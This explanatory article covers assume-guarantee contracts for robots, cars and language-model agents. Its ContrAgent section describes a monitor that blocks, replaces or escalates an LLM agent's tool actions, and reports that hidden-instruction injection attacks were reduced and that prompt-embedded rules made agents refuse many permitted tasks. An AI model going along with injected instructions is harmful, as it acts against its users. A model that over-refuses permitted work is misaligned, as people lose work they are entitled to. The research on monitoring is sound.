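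The warehouse robot provides a physical analogy. It needs 1.91 metres of clearance if nothing around it moves faster than 1 m/s. Suppose a trolley occasionally moves at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second, each time coming 10 centimetres closer than the robot allowed for. A robot that keeps 2.21 metres of clearance can tolerate three such lapses. If it then restores the full clearance, it can tolerate three more. A fourth lapse before then could lead to a collision.

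In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) look for strategies that withstand as many intermittent disturbances as possible, instead of fixing the number in advance. In *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014) add recovery transitions to a robot's controller so that, where possible, the robot can make progress towards its goals after a violation. Bloem and colleagues point out that recovery transitions are only a best effort. Unlike a *k*-resilient robot, this robot doesn't choose its normal behaviour to tolerate as many violations as possible.

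Counting lapses is useful only if the violator returns to the rule. An unmasked robot might never do so, and a designer then has to know which agents' compliance the guarantee depends on. In the two-agent example, it depends on the second robot's compliance, while the first may take either action. If both robots promised to wait, either could break the promise without causing a crash, but the team would get the reward for (1, 0) only if one of them broke it.

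This protection has a limit. Suppose ten robots share the corridor, and any two that enter together crash. A rule that lets only robot 1 enter fails if one other robot ignores it. A rule that bans all ten from entering still prevents crashes if one robot breaks it, but not if two do, because those two can crash into each other. No rule can prevent a crash between robots that ignore it. The ban still protects the robots that comply, because they stay outside the corridor however many others enter. A designer who expects some agents not to comply should state separately what the rule guarantees to the group and what it guarantees to those who follow it.

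RSS offers partial protection of this second kind. Its safety proof considers two cars at a time, so if both comply and can see each other, a violation by a third car doesn't by itself make them collide. However, if a reckless driver hits the front car and stops it instantly, the crash forces that car to break the rules by exceeding its braking limit. The car behind then needs to brake at 6.8 m/s², and if it fails to stop in time, the same thing may happen to the next car.

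### Guarantees that weaken in proportion

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that don't fail all at once. It is a position paper about language-model agents that plan and act through software tools or robots. One layer checks a plan against the user's instructions and policies, another checks whether the agent is certified to act in its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability at least 0.99, for example, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.97, even if the failures are not independent.

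These bounds become unreliable if the agent's surroundings or plans drift from those that engineers tested. Bensalem and colleagues therefore suggest "robust contracts", in which the guarantee should weaken at most in proportion to the violation if an assumption fails by no more than a tolerance *ε*.

The RSS following distance already has a property of this kind, if one measures the loss in metres. The rear car's shortfall is *u*²(*B*′ − *B*)/2*BB*′, which is at most *u*²(*B*′ − *B*)/2*B*². In the 56.5-metre example, each extra 1 m/s² of braking by the front car adds at most 3.1 metres to the rear car's shortfall. The impact speed has no such bound, because it grows with the square root of the shortfall. The Civic in the table exceeds the limit by less than a tenth as much as a car that brakes at 10 m/s², but the impact speed is about a third as high. A small violation can therefore cause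 a loss that is proportionate in metres but surprisingly large in impact speed. In the shield example, a single forbidden action by the unmasked robot can make the guarantee fail completely, so there is no useful proportion between violation and loss.

A designer would therefore have to choose the measure before proving that a contract is robust. Bensalem and colleagues limit the proposal to cases in which one can measure the distance between behaviours, and write that nobody has yet provided a suitable measure for the meanings that language models handle. Two plans may differ by a single word yet have very different consequences.

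The paper derives the probability bounds but neither proves nor tests the robust contracts, and it leaves a quantitative robustness theorem as an open problem. The architecture covers only a single agent. The paper doesn't settle how it could deal with other agents that mislead it, or how to update the contracts step by step as conditions change. For now, the proposal is a reasonable research aim rather than a way to protect agents that share a space.

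### Telling a failed assumption from a failed guarantee

To respond to a violation, an agent or its operator first has to find out what has failed. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a monitor called ContrAgent for language-model agents that use tools, for instance to issue refunds. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately and gives one of three verdicts at each step:

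- **Idle** means that the assumption has failed and no later event can repair it.
- **Fail** means that the guarantee has failed beyond repair but the assumption has not.
- **Active** means that neither has failed beyond repair.

The verdict can change during a run. In the earlier case, the first robot swerves at step 5 and the second swerves at step 9 to avoid it. If each contract assumes that the other robot keeps right, the verdict on the first robot is "fail" after step 5 but "idle" after step 9 and at the end of the run, even though the first robot caused the second to swerve. Abadi and Lamport's stricter requirement avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety guarantees, the verdicts during and after a run agree if the assumption held throughout. An investigator should therefore keep every verdict, not just the last one.

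The monitor checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and can block the action, replace it or ask a person. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 40 customer-service tasks from each of seven fields. With the monitor, the agent correctly refused 98% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, while its success rate on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. When they instead put the rules in the agent's instructions, it refused 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted tasks. A weaker model correctly refused only 45% of forbidden requests with the rules in its instructions, but 98% with the monitor.

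Another test replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in text that an agent would read. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Most of the attacks that still succeeded made no malicious tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

These are good results for controlling an agent's own actions, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor can tell the agent's failures from its environment's. The benchmarks measure how well it catches unsafe or forbidden behaviour, not how accurately it attributes failures. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the monitor.

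On a road, such a monitor could stop an automated car from braking too hard, but it couldn't stop the driver ahead from doing so. ContrAgent can also withhold incoming information that violates an assumption. This may protect a software agent from a malicious email, but a car must not ignore a sensor reading that shows the car in front braking harder than the contract allows.

### Changing the contract while the agents are running

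If violations continue, the agents may need a new contract. Wong and colleagues described an early method in 2014. A robot starts with a set of candidate assumptions about its surroundings and updates the set whenever it observes a violation. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) separates assumptions that an automatic repair may change from "hard" assumptions that it may not. The changeable ones describe what the robot's own skills achieve, such as where it ends up after a movement.

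*Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) describes how components can negotiate new assumptions without a central controller. A component that can't reach its target finds a smallest set of assumptions that would have to change. It calculates the full range of values that would work and sends it to the component that controls them. The receiver replies with a new value, passes a request of its own along the chain, or refuses.

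In their first example, one wind turbine stands behind another and gets 30% less wind, so it produces 4.76 units of energy when it needs at least 6. The calculation shows that the rear turbine could reach its target if the front turbine reduced its wind by no more than about 12%, and the rear turbine sends the front one this limit. They also ran a demonstration with a turbine, a controller and a household. When the wind fell from 7 to 6, the controller lowered the production goal without involving the household. At 3, the household turned off an appliance. At 1, no solution existed and the exchange failed.

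A following car could use the same method. Suppose another car cuts in 50 metres ahead and both are travelling at 20 m/s. With the other values unchanged, the rear car can respond safely only if the front car brakes at no more than 6.3 m/s², so it could send the front car this limit. The front car might refuse because it has to be able to brake at 8 m/s² for traffic further ahead. Until they agree, the rear car has no guarantee at its current speed and should widen the gap.

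Reinecke and Schupp argue that the exchange of messages always ends if the components form a chain, in which each influences at most one other and none influences a component before it. They assume that everything worked before the disturbance and that each component has an exact model of how its neighbour's choices affect its own target. They leave branches and loops to future work, and even two robots that rely on each other in a corridor form a loop. Their argument also doesn't show that the components stay safe during the exchange.

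Adalat and colleagues prove that agents can change contracts safely while they learn. The proof assumes that all the agents keep to their masks and switch together, between episodes, to a contract that a program has already certified. In traffic, there is never a moment when everyone starts again, and an agent that has just broken its promise may not keep to a new mask. The theorem therefore covers planned changes among cooperating agents, but not emergency repairs after a violation.

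An agent can make one kind of revision alone. Under the refinement rule for contracts, it may assume less about others if it still guarantees at least as much. For example, a driver who has seen cars brake at 10 m/s² can allow for this. At 20 m/s, the required gap grows from 56.5 to 61.5 metres. But if the driver slows gently to 19 m/s, the required gap is only 55.1 metres, so the existing gap is enough. This requires nothing new of the driver behind, who must already allow for braking of up to 8 m/s². The revision remains valid if other drivers go on learning, as long as they brake no harder than 10 m/s².

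Assuming more because others have behaved well so far is much riskier. Suppose a robot has met another 1,000 times at the corridor and the other has always waited. If the other robot's policy never changes and the encounters are independent, this supports a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the other robot is still learning, its past behaviour gives no such bound on what it will do next. If the two robots have taken turns waiting, each might also conclude that the other will wait, and then both go in. To rely on each other to wait, they need to certify a new contract together and have a safe way to stop until both have adopted it.
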